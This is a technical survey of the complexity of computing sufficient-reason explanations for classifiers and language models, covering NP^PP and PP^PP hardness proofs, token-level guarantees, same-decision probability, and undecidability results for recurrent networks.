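Wäldchen and colleagues studied the problem of deciding, given a Boolean circuit with $d$ input bits, one particular input and a number $k$, whether there is a δ-sufficient reason of at most $k$ bits. They proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, which means that it belongs to NP^PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. The theorem assumes that a fair coin flip sets each bit outside the reason.

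The hardness proof is a reduction from E-MAJ-SAT, a standard NP^PP-complete problem of deciding whether some setting of a circuit's first $k$ bits makes the output 1 for most settings of the remaining bits. In E-MAJ-SAT those $k$ bits can take any values, but a sufficient reason can only keep values from the given input. The proof therefore gives each of the $k$ bits a duplicate. In the given input, the original is 0 and the duplicate is 1, so keeping the original represents choosing 0 and keeping the duplicate represents choosing 1.

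The new circuit returns the old circuit's output if every original equals its duplicate. If any pair differs, an extra coin decides whether to flip that output, which makes it 1 exactly half the time. Let $m$ be the probability that all pairs match, and let $q$ be the probability that the old circuit outputs 1 when they do. The new circuit outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + m\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

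which exceeds one half exactly when $m$ is positive and $q$ exceeds one half.

The earlier filter is a small test case. It approves a request if the user has both an account and a confirmed age, or if there is no restricted term. Here, the restricted-term bit $x_3$ is the only bit to choose.

| Kept | Stands for | $m$ | $q$ | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original, 0 | $x_3 = 0$ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
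| the duplicate, 1 | $x_3 = 1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| both | no setting | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| neither | a random setting | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0.5625 |

Keeping both copies never works. Keeping neither works only if the average over the two settings exceeds one half, in which case the value for at least one setting does too. A successful choice of what to keep therefore exists exactly when the E-MAJ-SAT instance has a solution.

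The proof still has to change the threshold from "more than half" to "at least δ", which it does by combining the output with extra random bits. It must also stop the solver from using its $k$ bits outside the intended group. For each bit in the group, it adds a condition that is certain to hold if the solver uses one of its $k$ bits there, and holds with probability 3/4 otherwise. Missing three of these conditions would reduce the probability to at most $0.75^3$, or about 0.42, which is below δ, so the solver can use at most two bits elsewhere. Those two bits don't help, because the proof splits every other bit into three copies whose combined value stays random until all three are kept.

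Approximating the smallest reason is also hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any α above 0. Keeping the entire input already achieves a factor of $d$.

*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of this. The proof starts from the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether any input satisfies a given formula. It constructs a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is satisfied or if a long list of extra bits are all 1, and considers how to explain the classifier's output on an all-1s input. Each variable of the formula has several copies and counts as 1 only if all of them are 1, so a variable with no kept copies almost always becomes 0. If the formula has a solution, keeping the copies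 of the variables that are 1 in that solution is enough to secure the output. If it has no solution, only the extra bits can secure the output, and nearly all of them must be kept.

For a formula with 10 variables, δ = 0.9 and 10,001 extra bits, the construction needs 7 copies of each variable. The smallest reason then has at most 70 bits if the formula has a solution and at least 10,000 bits if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the original problem. The proof can make the gap as wide as any polynomial.

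Circuits with yes-or-no inputs are a special case of neural networks. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the hardness results to networks with any discrete or continuous inputs. It also covers the case where everything outside the reason is replaced with one fixed filler, such as the mask token some language models see in training. Checking a candidate set then takes a single run of the network, but finding the smallest set that passes remains NP-complete. The number of possible sets is therefore an obstacle by itself, apart from the difficulty that random replacement adds.

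### Strict reasons and linear models

At δ = 1, the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model that take yes-or-no inputs.

| Model | Is this set a strict sufficient reason? | Is there one with at most $k$ features? | How many ways of filling in the other features give output 1? |
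|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | P | NP-complete | P |
| Linear model | P | P | #P-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete | #P-complete |

The results for neural networks hold even when the number of layers is small and fixed, so a shallow network is not necessarily easier to explain in this sense.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses an example with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gives a sum of 6, so the output is 1. A feature's importance is the amount by which the sum would fall if the feature changed. The importances here are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. A negative importance means that the feature's current value counts against the output. The table keeps the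 features in order of importance.

| Features kept | Lowest possible sum | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest strict reason has three features. No pair does better than features 1 and 3, because in a linear model the $k$ most important features are always the best $k$ to keep. Ranking features by importance therefore replaces the search through all possible sets, and checking a set only requires giving every other feature its worst value.

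When δ is below 1, checking whether a set of features is δ-sufficient requires counting, which is #P-complete even for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason unless every #P counting problem can be solved in polynomial time. However, the ordering of features by importance remains correct when the other features are set by fair coin flips, so only the probabilities need to be estimated, which sampling can do. Their algorithm picks a random target close to δ and uses binary search to find the first set in the ordering that reaches it. It runs in polynomial time and succeeds with high probability, but for a slightly different δ. The proof depends on fair coin flips and does not carry over directly to features with unequal probabilities.

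Relaxing δ can also make the explanation much shorter. In another of their examples, a linear model has 1,000 features, one with weight 1,000 and the others with weight 1, and a threshold of 1,250. All features are 1. A strict reason needs the heavy feature and 250 others. The heavy feature alone preserves the output with probability above 0.999999, because when the other 999 features are independently set to 0 or 1 with equal probability, at least 250 of them are almost always 1. Small changes in δ can thus greatly change the size of a reason, and a short explanation is hard to interpret without its δ.

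### Why keeping more can preserve less

In the filter example, keeping the restricted term lowered the probability of approval. When a fair coin sets a bit, the probability of a label is the average of its probabilities under the bit's current and opposite values. If the label is more likely under the opposite value, keeping the bit at its current value lowers the label's probability from that average to the smaller of the two.

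Because of this effect, dropping features one at a time can miss a subset-minimal reason when δ is below 1. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen even with yes-or-no features. Its example amounts to a classifier that outputs 1 unless exactly two of its three bits are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), keeping any one or two bits preserves the output with probability 1/2, and keeping none preserves it with probability 5/8. At δ = 5/8, the procedure therefore keeps all three bits, although the empty set is enough.

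The procedure quickly finds a subset-minimal strict reason for a decision tree. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason for decision trees when δ is part of the input and may be below 1. Counting is easy for decision trees, so all of this difficulty comes from the search. Arenas and colleagues also proved that finding a smallest reason is hard for every fixed δ, but left open whether finding a subset-minimal one is hard for a fixed δ.

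Monotone classifiers, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, are an exception. If the output is 1, keeping a 1 never lowers the probability of that output and keeping a 0 never raises it, so dropping features one at a time works again if counting is easy. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that the procedure also gives subset-minimal reasons for linear models if the features are independent. Language models don't have this regularity in general, because the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it.

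### One named text

For one full sequence $y$, definition (b) requires a share δ of the redrawn prompts to give $y$ a probability of at least τ. Below, we adapt Wäldchen and colleagues' proof that their problem is in NP^PP to this case.

To compute $p(y \mid z)$ for a redrawn prompt $z$, the software runs the network once for each token of the known text $y$ and multiplies the token probabilities. If these probabilities are fractions with a moderate number of digits, as on real hardware, comparing the product with τ takes time polynomial in the size of the network and the lengths of the prompt and the text.

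For a proposed set $S$, a PP test can then decide whether a large enough share of redrawn prompts passes this comparison, as long as the replacement distribution is easy to sample from. Searching over all sets of at most $k$ prompt tokens adds the NP part, so the whole problem stays in NP^PP. It is also NP^PP-hard for δ between 1/2 and 1 if the network can compute any circuit, because the text might be a single token that gives the circuit's output.

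Definition (c), which averages the text's probability over redrawn prompts, also stays in NP^PP. The PP test can draw a prompt, generate a text from the model and count how often that text is $y$. Greedy decoding and sampling with fixed random draws are simpler because each prompt produces exactly one text to compare with $y$. At δ = 1, checking a set under definition (b) is in coNP and finding a smallest one is in Σ2p, as for a classifier.

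By this measure, a 500-token reply is no harder to explain than its first token. This holds only for a specific text, whose probability is a single product of token probabilities. An event such as "the model refuses" may cover too many texts to add up one by one. A single token and a full text fall in the same complexity class because a general network can do all the difficult computation before it writes its first token. Seeing how the choice of target affects the difficulty requires a network simple enough that a single token is easy to explain.

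### Changing only the target

The next comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the target. It is derived here from Barceló and colleagues' theorems and is not a published result.

The model has a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. Each token is the output of one threshold gate, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the prompt bits and the earlier tokens reaches a threshold. The weights may differ from step to step. Decoding is greedy and δ = 1.

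For a single token with the prefix held fixed, the earlier tokens add a constant to the sum, which leaves a linear model of the prompt bits. Keeping the most important bits therefore gives a smallest reason in polynomial time.

A strict reason for the full greedy text is a set of bits that works for every token with the prefix held fixed, so checking a set takes one easy check per token. Finding a smallest set is harder, because different bits may work for different tokens, and the best set for one token can be a poor choice for the whole text.

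Take the prompt (1, 1, 1, 1) and a model that writes four tokens:

| Token | Is 1 if at least one of these bits is 1 | Smallest reasons for this token alone |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 and 2 | bit 1, or bit 2 |
| second | 2 and 3 | bit 2, or bit 3 |
| third | 3 and 4 | bit 3, or bit 4 |
| fourth | 1 and 4 | bit 1, or bit 4 |

The text is 1111. Each token needs one bit from its pair, so a reason for the text must include at least one bit from each of the pairs {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {1,4}. No single bit is enough, because each appears in only two of the pairs. Bits 1 and 3 together are enough, and so are bits 2 and 4. Someone who explained the tokens separately might choose bit 1, then 2, then 3, then 4, and end up with the whole prompt.

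Choosing the fewest elements that include at least one from every set is the hitting-set problem. When every set is a pair, this is the vertex cover problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. Vertex cover is NP-complete, and any instance of it can be turned into a text of this kind with one token per link. Since checking a proposed reason is easy, finding a smallest reason for the full text is NP-complete for this model.

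A subset-minimal reason is still easy to find, because dropping one bit at a time works for strict reasons. But it can be much longer than the shortest reason. If a reason must include at least one bit from each of the sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, a procedure that drops bit 1 first must keep bits 2, 3 and 4, although bit 1 alone would have been enough. Short reasons can also be quick to find, even though the problem is NP-complete. An algorithm that Barceló and colleagues mention solves vertex cover in time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the network, where $k$ is the number of points allowed. At $k = 10$, $2^k$ is only 1,024.

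Many people care only about the final answer, which is the last token, and would accept any intermediate steps that lead to it. The model must then generate the earlier tokens again each time the prompt is changed. These tokens act as the gates of a circuit, and the last token is its output. Because threshold gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, this circuit can be any Boolean circuit. Checking a reason for the final answer is therefore coNP-complete and finding a smallest one is Σ2p-complete, just as for a neural network.

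A three-token example shows that the sufficient reason for a token can depend on whether the earlier output tokens are held fixed or regenerated when the prompt changes. The first token is 1 if both of two prompt bits are 1, the second is 1 if at least one of them is, and the third is 1 if the second token is 1 and the first is 0. The third token is therefore 1 only when the bits differ. For the prompt (1, 1), the model writes 110. If the first two tokens are held fixed, changing the prompt cannot change the third, so the empty set of prompt bits is a sufficient reason for it. If the model regenerates them, changing either bit alone changes the third token, so a sufficient reason must include both bits.

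| Target at δ = 1 | Checking a set | Finding a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| One token, with the prefix held fixed | P | P |
| The full greedy text | P | NP-complete |
| The final token, with earlier tokens free to change | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

Explaining the final answer is harder than explaining the full text, even though any reason for the full text is also a reason for its last token, so the answer's smallest reason is never larger. For example, a model might copy a prompt bit, write its opposite and then write 1 if either of those two tokens is 1. The last token is always 1, so its smallest reason is empty, while the smallest reason for the full text is the bit. It's obvious here that the last token never changes, but in a long text, confirming this can amount to checking that a large circuit outputs 1 for every input.

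The full text is easier to check because its intermediate tokens record the result of every gate, so each step can be checked separately if all of them must stay the same. That record is lost if the tokens can change, so the hardest of these questions is why a model gave an answer, regardless of the reasoning it might have written first.

### How much simple token rules can compute

Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that a linear next-token predictor, which applies a single threshold gate at each step, can compute any function that a threshold circuit with at most $T$ gates can compute. It does this in $T$ steps by writing one gate's output per step. For instance, one linear rule cannot tell whether two bits differ, but three in sequence can, as in the example above. A threshold circuit of polynomial size can reproduce any polynomial-time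 algorithm on inputs of a given length, so a linear predictor that writes enough intermediate tokens can too.

Malach counts a function as computed if the last token is correct, whatever the earlier tokens are. This convention matches the final-answer target and explains why that target is hard for such a simple model. In an experiment, a similar linear model with about 162 million parameters learned to write short children's stories. The stories were often grammatical and coherent, though worse than those of standard language models.

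The proof lets each step use its own weights, which is unrealistic because a real language model uses the same network at every step. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) removes this limitation by proving that one threshold neuron, with the same weights at every step, can reproduce any threshold circuit. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the number of steps grows in proportion to $s^2$.

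Their neuron weights each earlier token according to how many steps ago it appeared. If two pairs of gates are the same number of steps apart, they must share a weight, even if the circuit needs two different ones. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the gates so that every pair is a different distance apart. For example, four gates could write their outputs at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, which gives each distance from 1 to 6 exactly once. At all other steps the neuron writes 0.

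Before the neuron starts, a fixed procedure converts the prompt into a longer input. This procedure depends only on the number of prompt bits and gates, so it can count as part of the model, and reasons still refer to the original bits. The hardness results above then also hold for a model that reuses its weights. The final token is still the output of an arbitrary circuit. The full text contains the gates' outputs at known steps and zeros at all other steps. Since the zeros never change, the hitting-set problem remains.

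These results concern what some setting of the weights can do, and a trained model may never contain the circuits that make explanation hard. But even if a model chooses each token by a simple rule, its answer at the end of a long text may still be hard to explain.

### Combining token guarantees below certainty

Below δ = 1, small risks for individual tokens can add up. Suppose someone keeps a set $S$ of prompt tokens and finds that, with the prefix held fixed, the greedy choice for token $t$ changes for a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the redrawn prompts. If a redrawn prompt changes the text, there must be a first token that differs. Everything before that token is still the original prefix, so the prompt already counts towards that token's share. Adding up the shares gives

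$$P_S(\text{text unchanged}) \ge 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t.$$

This applies the union bound, a standard inequality, to the tokens of a text. For 100 tokens, it gives very different results for two guarantees that both sound high.

| Guarantee for each token | Union bound for 100 tokens | If changes to different tokens are independent | If the same prompts change every token |
|---|---|---|---|
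| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |

If each token of a 100-token text stays the same with probability 0.99, the union bound guarantees nothing about the full text, which may never stay the same. Suppose the rest of the prompt has 100 equally likely replacements, and each changes one token, a different one each time. Each token then stays the same under 99 of the 100 replacements, but every replacement changes the text. To guarantee that a 1,000-token text stays the same with probability 0.9, the per-token probability must be at least 0.9999.

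The bound requires the same set $S$ for every token. A set formed by merging separate 0.999-sufficient reasons for the tokens must itself be checked for every token. Conversely, a set that preserves the greedy text with probability δ also preserves each token with at least that probability when the prefix is held fixed.

The bound can be far too low for a final answer. In the three-token example, changing the prompt from (1, 1) to (0, 0) changes the text from 110 to 000 but leaves the last token the same. Similarly, the wording of a long piece of reasoning can change for almost every redrawn prompt while the answer hardly ever changes. A token-by-token guarantee would then be close to zero, even though the answer is stable.

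## Complexity results for a distribution over continuations

The probability that a model writes one particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. The probability that a model refuses a request is the sum of these products over every text that counts as a refusal. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of finding the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". In an autoregressive model, the last token's probability depends on everything before it, so the exact answer is a sum over all possible beginnings. A ten-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2 × 10^42 possible beginnings. If the tokens were independent, the probability of "love" at the last position would be enough.

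Deciding whether a text belongs to the event can also be difficult. If a neural network scores texts for toxicity, its score for the first half of a text generally doesn't help compute its score for the whole. The results below set this problem aside by assuming that we can quickly check whether a complete text belongs to the event. Until the discussion of unlimited length, they also assume that text length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

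### A model that tests a formula

Many sums with a huge number of terms have shortcuts. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that a shortcut for all autoregressive models would also solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. They start with a logical formula in $n$ true-or-false variables and build a model that works as follows:

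1. It writes $n$ tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Together they assign a truth value to every variable.
2. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text at once.
3. If not, it writes one of two filler tokens, $b_0$ or $b_1$, with probability 1/2 each, and then ends the text.

Each step is easy to compute because testing one assignment takes little time. Take the formula $(v_1 \vee v_2) \wedge (\neg v_1 \vee \neg v_2)$, which is true when exactly one of its two variables is true.

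| First two tokens | Formula | Complete texts | Probability of each text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | false | $00b_0$ and $00b_1$ | 1/8 |
| 01 | true | 01 | 1/4 |
| 10 | true | 10 | 1/4 |
| 11 | false | $11b_0$ and $11b_1$ | 1/8 |

An assignment that makes the formula true puts its whole probability of $2^{-n}$ on one text, while any other assignment splits the same probability between two texts. If any assignment makes the formula true, the most probable text therefore contains one. If none does, as with $v_1 \wedge \neg v_1$, all the texts are equally probable. Finding the most probable text is NP-hard, because anyone who could always do it could decide whether a formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because the first $n$ choices are all ties. If the software breaks ties in favour of 0 and $b_0$, it writes $00b_0$, which has half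 the probability of the best text.

The probability that the text ends right after $n$ tokens is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. In the example, it is 2/4. Multiplying the exact probability by $2^n$ gives the number of solutions, so computing the probability exactly is #P-hard. Checking whether a given text ends after $n$ tokens only requires counting its tokens, so all the difficulty comes from the model.

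Pachet and Roy also conclude that it is hard to sample exactly from only the texts that had a certain outcome. The software must compute, at every step, how likely each next token is to lead to the outcome, and that is the hard sum again. Fixing a text's ending is therefore harder than fixing its beginning, from which the model can simply continue. Practical tools take shortcuts that distort the result. Suppose a model starts with "a" or "b" with equal probability, and then ends with a full stop with probability 0.9 after "a" and 0.1 after "b". Among the texts that end in a full stop, nine in ten start with "a". A tool that draws the first token as usual and then forces the full stop produces "a" only half the time, which hides the connection between the beginning and the outcome.

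### One threshold or two

A δ-sufficient reason adds a second source of randomness, the redrawn prompt $z$. There are two ways to combine it with the model's own randomness. The simpler one takes an average and requires

$$E_S[p(A \mid z)] \ge \delta,$$

where $A$ is the event. As in definition (c), prompts and texts go into a single count, so checking a set $S$ is a PP problem, and finding a set of at most $k$ tokens stays in NP^PP, as for a classifier.

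Definition (d) instead requires $A$ to have probability at least τ for a share δ of the redrawn prompts. One run of the model is not enough to determine whether a prompt reaches τ, because that depends on the prompt's whole output distribution. Checking the definition therefore requires a separate count for each prompt to determine whether it reaches τ, then a count of the prompts that do.

The request filter from the earlier sections illustrates the difference. Suppose the prompt is a single bit, $x_3$, which is 1 if the request contains a restricted term. The model writes two coin flips for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then the filter's decision. Approval has probability 1 if $x_3 = 0$ and 1/4 if $x_3 = 1$. The average is 0.625, but approval is likely for only half of the prompts. Now let $x_3 = 0$ and set both thresholds to 0.6. The empty set is then a sufficient reason for approval under the averaged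 definition, but a reason under definition (d) has to include $x_3$.

### Why checking one set is PP^PP-hard

The nested counts have the same form as the standard PP^PP-complete problem, which Darwiche calls MAJ-MAJ-SAT. The problem is to decide whether most settings of $u$ make a circuit φ(u, v) output 1 for most settings of $v$. The reduction below is derived here and is not a published theorem.

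Let $u$ have $n$ bits and $v$ have $r$ bits. The prompt consists of $u$ and one extra bit, the switch. The model writes the bits of $v$ as $r$ fair coin flips, then writes one last token, which is φ(u, v) if the switch is 0 and 1 if the switch is 1. Let $A$ be the event that the last token is 1. The switch is 1 in the user's prompt, so $A$ is certain for that prompt.

Now consider the empty set, with fair coins redrawing the whole prompt. Half of the redrawn prompts have the switch at 1 and make $A$ certain. For the others, $p(A \mid z)$ is the share of settings of $v$ that give output 1. If $q$ is the share of settings of $u$ for which this exceeds one half, then $A$ has probability above one half for a share

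$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

of all redrawn prompts. This is more than 3/4 exactly when $q$ is more than 1/2, which is the MAJ-MAJ-SAT condition. Definition (d) says "at least" where MAJ-MAJ-SAT says "more than", but all these shares are whole multiples of $2^{-r}$ or $2^{-(n+1)}$. Setting τ to $1/2 + 2^{-r}$ and δ to $3/4 + 2^{-(n+1)}$ closes the gap.

Checking a single set under definition (d) is therefore PP^PP-hard. It is also in PP^PP, because an algorithm can draw a prompt at random, call a PP subroutine to compare $p(A \mid z)$ with τ, and take the majority over prompts. So the problem is PP^PP-complete. The result for definition (d) holds even when each token is just a coin flip or the output of one threshold gate, because the model can write out the circuit's gates one at a time before the last token.

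The original model, without the extra gate tokens, also works for definition (e), which requires the whole output distribution to stay within a total variation distance ε. For the user's prompt, every text is a random $v$ followed by 1. For another prompt with the switch at 0, it is a random $v$ followed by φ(u, v). The distance between the two distributions is the share of settings of $v$ for which φ(u, v) = 0, or $1 - p(A \mid z)$, so it is at most 1 − τ exactly when the probability is at least τ. For the upper bound, *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) proves that comparing this distance with a threshold is a PP problem for a simple kind of model whose texts have limited length. The method is to pick a text and weight it by the difference between its two probabilities. It needs only the probability of one text at a time, so it also works for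 autoregressive models.

A strict guarantee (δ = 1) removes only the outer count, which is over prompts. A single prompt that makes the event too improbable disqualifies a set, but recognising such a prompt still requires a count over texts. Checking a set is then coNP^PP-complete, though it is only in coNP when the event is one named text. Greedy decoding or fixed random draws remove the inner count instead, because each prompt then gives one text, and the search for a set returns to NP^PP.

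Explanations of what would change the output are no easier. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a δ-contrastive reason if redrawing its values, with all other features fixed, changes the prediction with probability above δ. For a refusal, this would be a set of words whose replacement usually makes refusal improbable. A set is a δ-contrastive reason exactly when the remaining features are not a (1 − δ)-sufficient reason, so checking one also checks the other.

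### Searching for a small reason

Finding a reason of at most $k$ tokens under definition (d) involves choosing a set of tokens and checking it in PP^PP. The problem is therefore in NP with a PP^PP oracle, written NP^(PP^PP), and is complete for that class if τ and δ are part of the input. The proof is again a derivation, and it reuses the duplicated bits from Wäldchen and colleagues' theorem about classifiers.

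Let φ(w, u, v) be a circuit in which $w$ has $k$ bits. Deciding whether there is a $w$ such that, for most $u$, the circuit outputs 1 for most $v$ is complete for NP^(PP^PP) by a standard result on nested counting classes. The user's prompt contains an original and a duplicate of each bit of $w$, set to 0 and 1 as before. It also encodes each bit of $u$ and one extra coin $c$ as the parity of $k + 1$ prompt bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). Someone who may keep only $k$ prompt bits can therefore never fix $c$ or any bit of $u$.

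The model writes $v$ as coin flips. Its last token is φ(w, u, v) if every original equals its duplicate, and $c$ otherwise. In the user's prompt $c$ is 1, so the last token is 1. Let $m$ be the probability that all the pairs match after the redrawing, and let $q$ be the share of the matching prompts for which a last token of 1 has probability above one half. The share of all redrawn prompts for which it does is

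$$\tfrac{1}{2} + m\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

the same expression as in the proof for classifiers. By the same argument, a reason of at most $k$ tokens exists exactly when some setting of $w$ works. The proof sets δ just above one half and does not settle what happens when δ is fixed in advance at, say, 0.9. It also covers definition (e), because the user's prompt always leads to a last token of 1.

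| What the kept tokens must preserve | Checking a set | Finding a set of at most $k$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of one named text, for a share δ of prompts | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| The average probability of an event | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| The probability of an event, for a share δ of prompts | PP^PP-complete | NP^(PP^PP)-complete |
| The output distribution, for a share δ of prompts | PP^PP-complete | NP^(PP^PP)-complete |

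All of these problems are in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. PP problems can be solved with a single exact count, but Kiefer cites Toda's theorem, which implies that a fast method for them would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that includes NP, coNP and Σ2p. Replacing two nested counts with one therefore doesn't make exact answers practical in the worst case. The replacement matters more for special kinds of model, where a single count is sometimes easy even though the nested count isn't.

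### The same-decision probability

Nested thresholds were familiar from Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, each with a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Suppose a doctor operates if the probability of a disease $d$, given the evidence $e$, is at least $T$. The same-decision probability is the probability that this decision would stand if the doctor also learned the values $h$ of some further variables. Hsieh and Jiang, in *Encoding Probabilistic Graphical Models into Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, write it as

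$$\sum_h \big[\Pr(d \mid e, h) \ge T\big]\, \Pr(h \mid e),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. The evidence corresponds to the kept part of a prompt, $h$ to the redrawn part, and $\Pr(d \mid e, h)$ to the probability of the event. Deciding whether the sum exceeds a given number is PP^PP-complete. Chen, Choi and Darwiche, in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, propose using it to decide when to stop gathering information.

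*Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks*, by Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, gives a small example in which a programme chair accepts a paper if the probability that it is good is at least 0.6. One paper in five is good. The first reviewer likes 70% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, and the second likes 60% of good papers and 10% of bad ones.

| Reviews | Probability of these reviews | Probability that the paper is good | Decision |
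|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.10 | 0.84 | accept |
| Only the first positive | 0.20 | 0.28 | reject |
| Only the second positive | 0.10 | 0.36 | reject |
| Both negative | 0.60 | 0.04 | reject |

Before reading any reviews, the chair would reject the paper, because it has only a 0.2 probability of being good. The reviews would change this decision with probability 0.1, so the same-decision probability is 0.9.

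Choi and colleagues then suppose that the chair has time to read only one assessment, either from one of the two reviewers or from an area chair who has seen both reviews. The second reviewer's assessment leaves the least uncertainty about the paper's quality. But a decision based on the area chair's assessment agrees with the decision based on both reviews for 92% of papers, compared with 90% for a decision based on either reviewer's. So the most informative feature is not always the best for preserving a decision. Their measure averages over all possible values of the chosen assessment, whereas a sufficient reason concerns the values in one actual prompt.

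For some models, only the average is easy to compute. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck note that the same-decision probability is NP-hard to compute even in a naive Bayes model, where the features are independent once the class is known. The average prediction takes polynomial time for several combinations of model and data distribution, such as decision trees with distributions represented by a suitable circuit. The average also gives a lower bound on the nested quantity, using their result from the section on definitions. In the filter example with τ = 0.5, the bound is (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the true share is 0.5.

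Some programs solve the nested problem exactly. Choi and colleagues translate the network into a circuit and compute the answer from it in time proportional to the circuit's size, which can be exponential. Hsieh and Jiang translate the problem into a logical formula with random variables, and their solver handled several cases that earlier tools could not. Neither approach extends easily to neural networks. Ahmed and colleagues point out that translating even a single neuron into such a circuit is NP-hard.

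### Texts of unlimited length

If texts can be arbitrarily long, some of these problems become undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network gives at least one text a probability above a given value. A recurrent network is an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory.

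Their proof uses a network that writes only the letter a and simulates any given computer program in its memory, one step per letter. While the program runs, the probability of ending the text shrinks rapidly. If the program halts after $T$ steps, ending the text later becomes likely, and the text with $3T - 5$ letters has a probability of at least 0.25. If the program never halts, every finite text has a probability below 0.12. An algorithm that could tell whether any text has a probability above 0.12 could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the problem remains undecidable when only texts that match a given pattern count, because the pattern can be one that every text matches.

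When the simulated program never halts, the network gives more than 85% of its probability to texts that never end. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a model tight if finite texts receive all the probability. For tight models, a simple algorithm can decide whether any text has a probability above 0.3. It lists texts one after another and adds up their probabilities. Once the total passes 0.7, no unlisted text can exceed 0.3. The search always ends, but Chen, Gilroy and colleagues prove that no computable function of the network's size limits how long the most probable text can be. With a polynomial limit on length, the problem is NP-complete, as Pachet and Roy also found. Even finding a text whose probability is arbitrarily close to the maximum is then NP-hard.

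Comparing two distributions has similar limits. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks give every text the same probability. Hidden Markov models are simpler, with a fixed number of states. At each step they output a letter and move to a new state at random, so the text may not show which state the model is in. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two of them define the same distribution, but Kiefer proves that no algorithm can decide whether their total variation distance exceeds a given number.

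The proof starts from a machine that reads a word and accepts it with some probability. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine accepts at least one word with probability above one half. Kiefer turns the machine into two hidden Markov models that generate random words with the same probabilities and then add a final mark. The first adds $f$ or $b$ with equal probability. The second adds $f$ with the probability that the machine accepts the word, and otherwise adds a third mark. If the machine accepts no word with probability above one half, the first model gives every text ending in $f$ at least as much probability as the second does, and the distance between the models equals an easily computed number. If the machine accepts even one word with probability above one half, the distance is larger than that number.

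The excess can be tiny, because a long word is very improbable. This is why the distance can be approximated even when comparing it with a threshold is undecidable. Kiefer gives an algorithm that approximates the distance to any chosen accuracy with polynomial memory, and proves that the task is #P-hard when the permitted error may be exponentially small. The task is still #P-hard for models whose texts have limited length.

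Deployed language models have a maximum output length and store numbers with fixed precision, so listing every possible text would in principle answer any of these questions. The practical obstacle is the number of terms in the sums. The undecidability results mainly rule out a general method that works for texts of any length.

### Models with a small memory

The sums become easy when a model remembers little. Suppose a model writes a's and b's, and each letter depends only on the one before it. After an a, the next letter is b with probability 0.2. After a b, it is b with probability 0.7. If the prompt ends in a, the probability that the third letter is b is a sum over four texts:

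| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| aab | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 |
| abb | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112 |
| bab | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012 |
| bbb | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 |
| Total | 0.350 |

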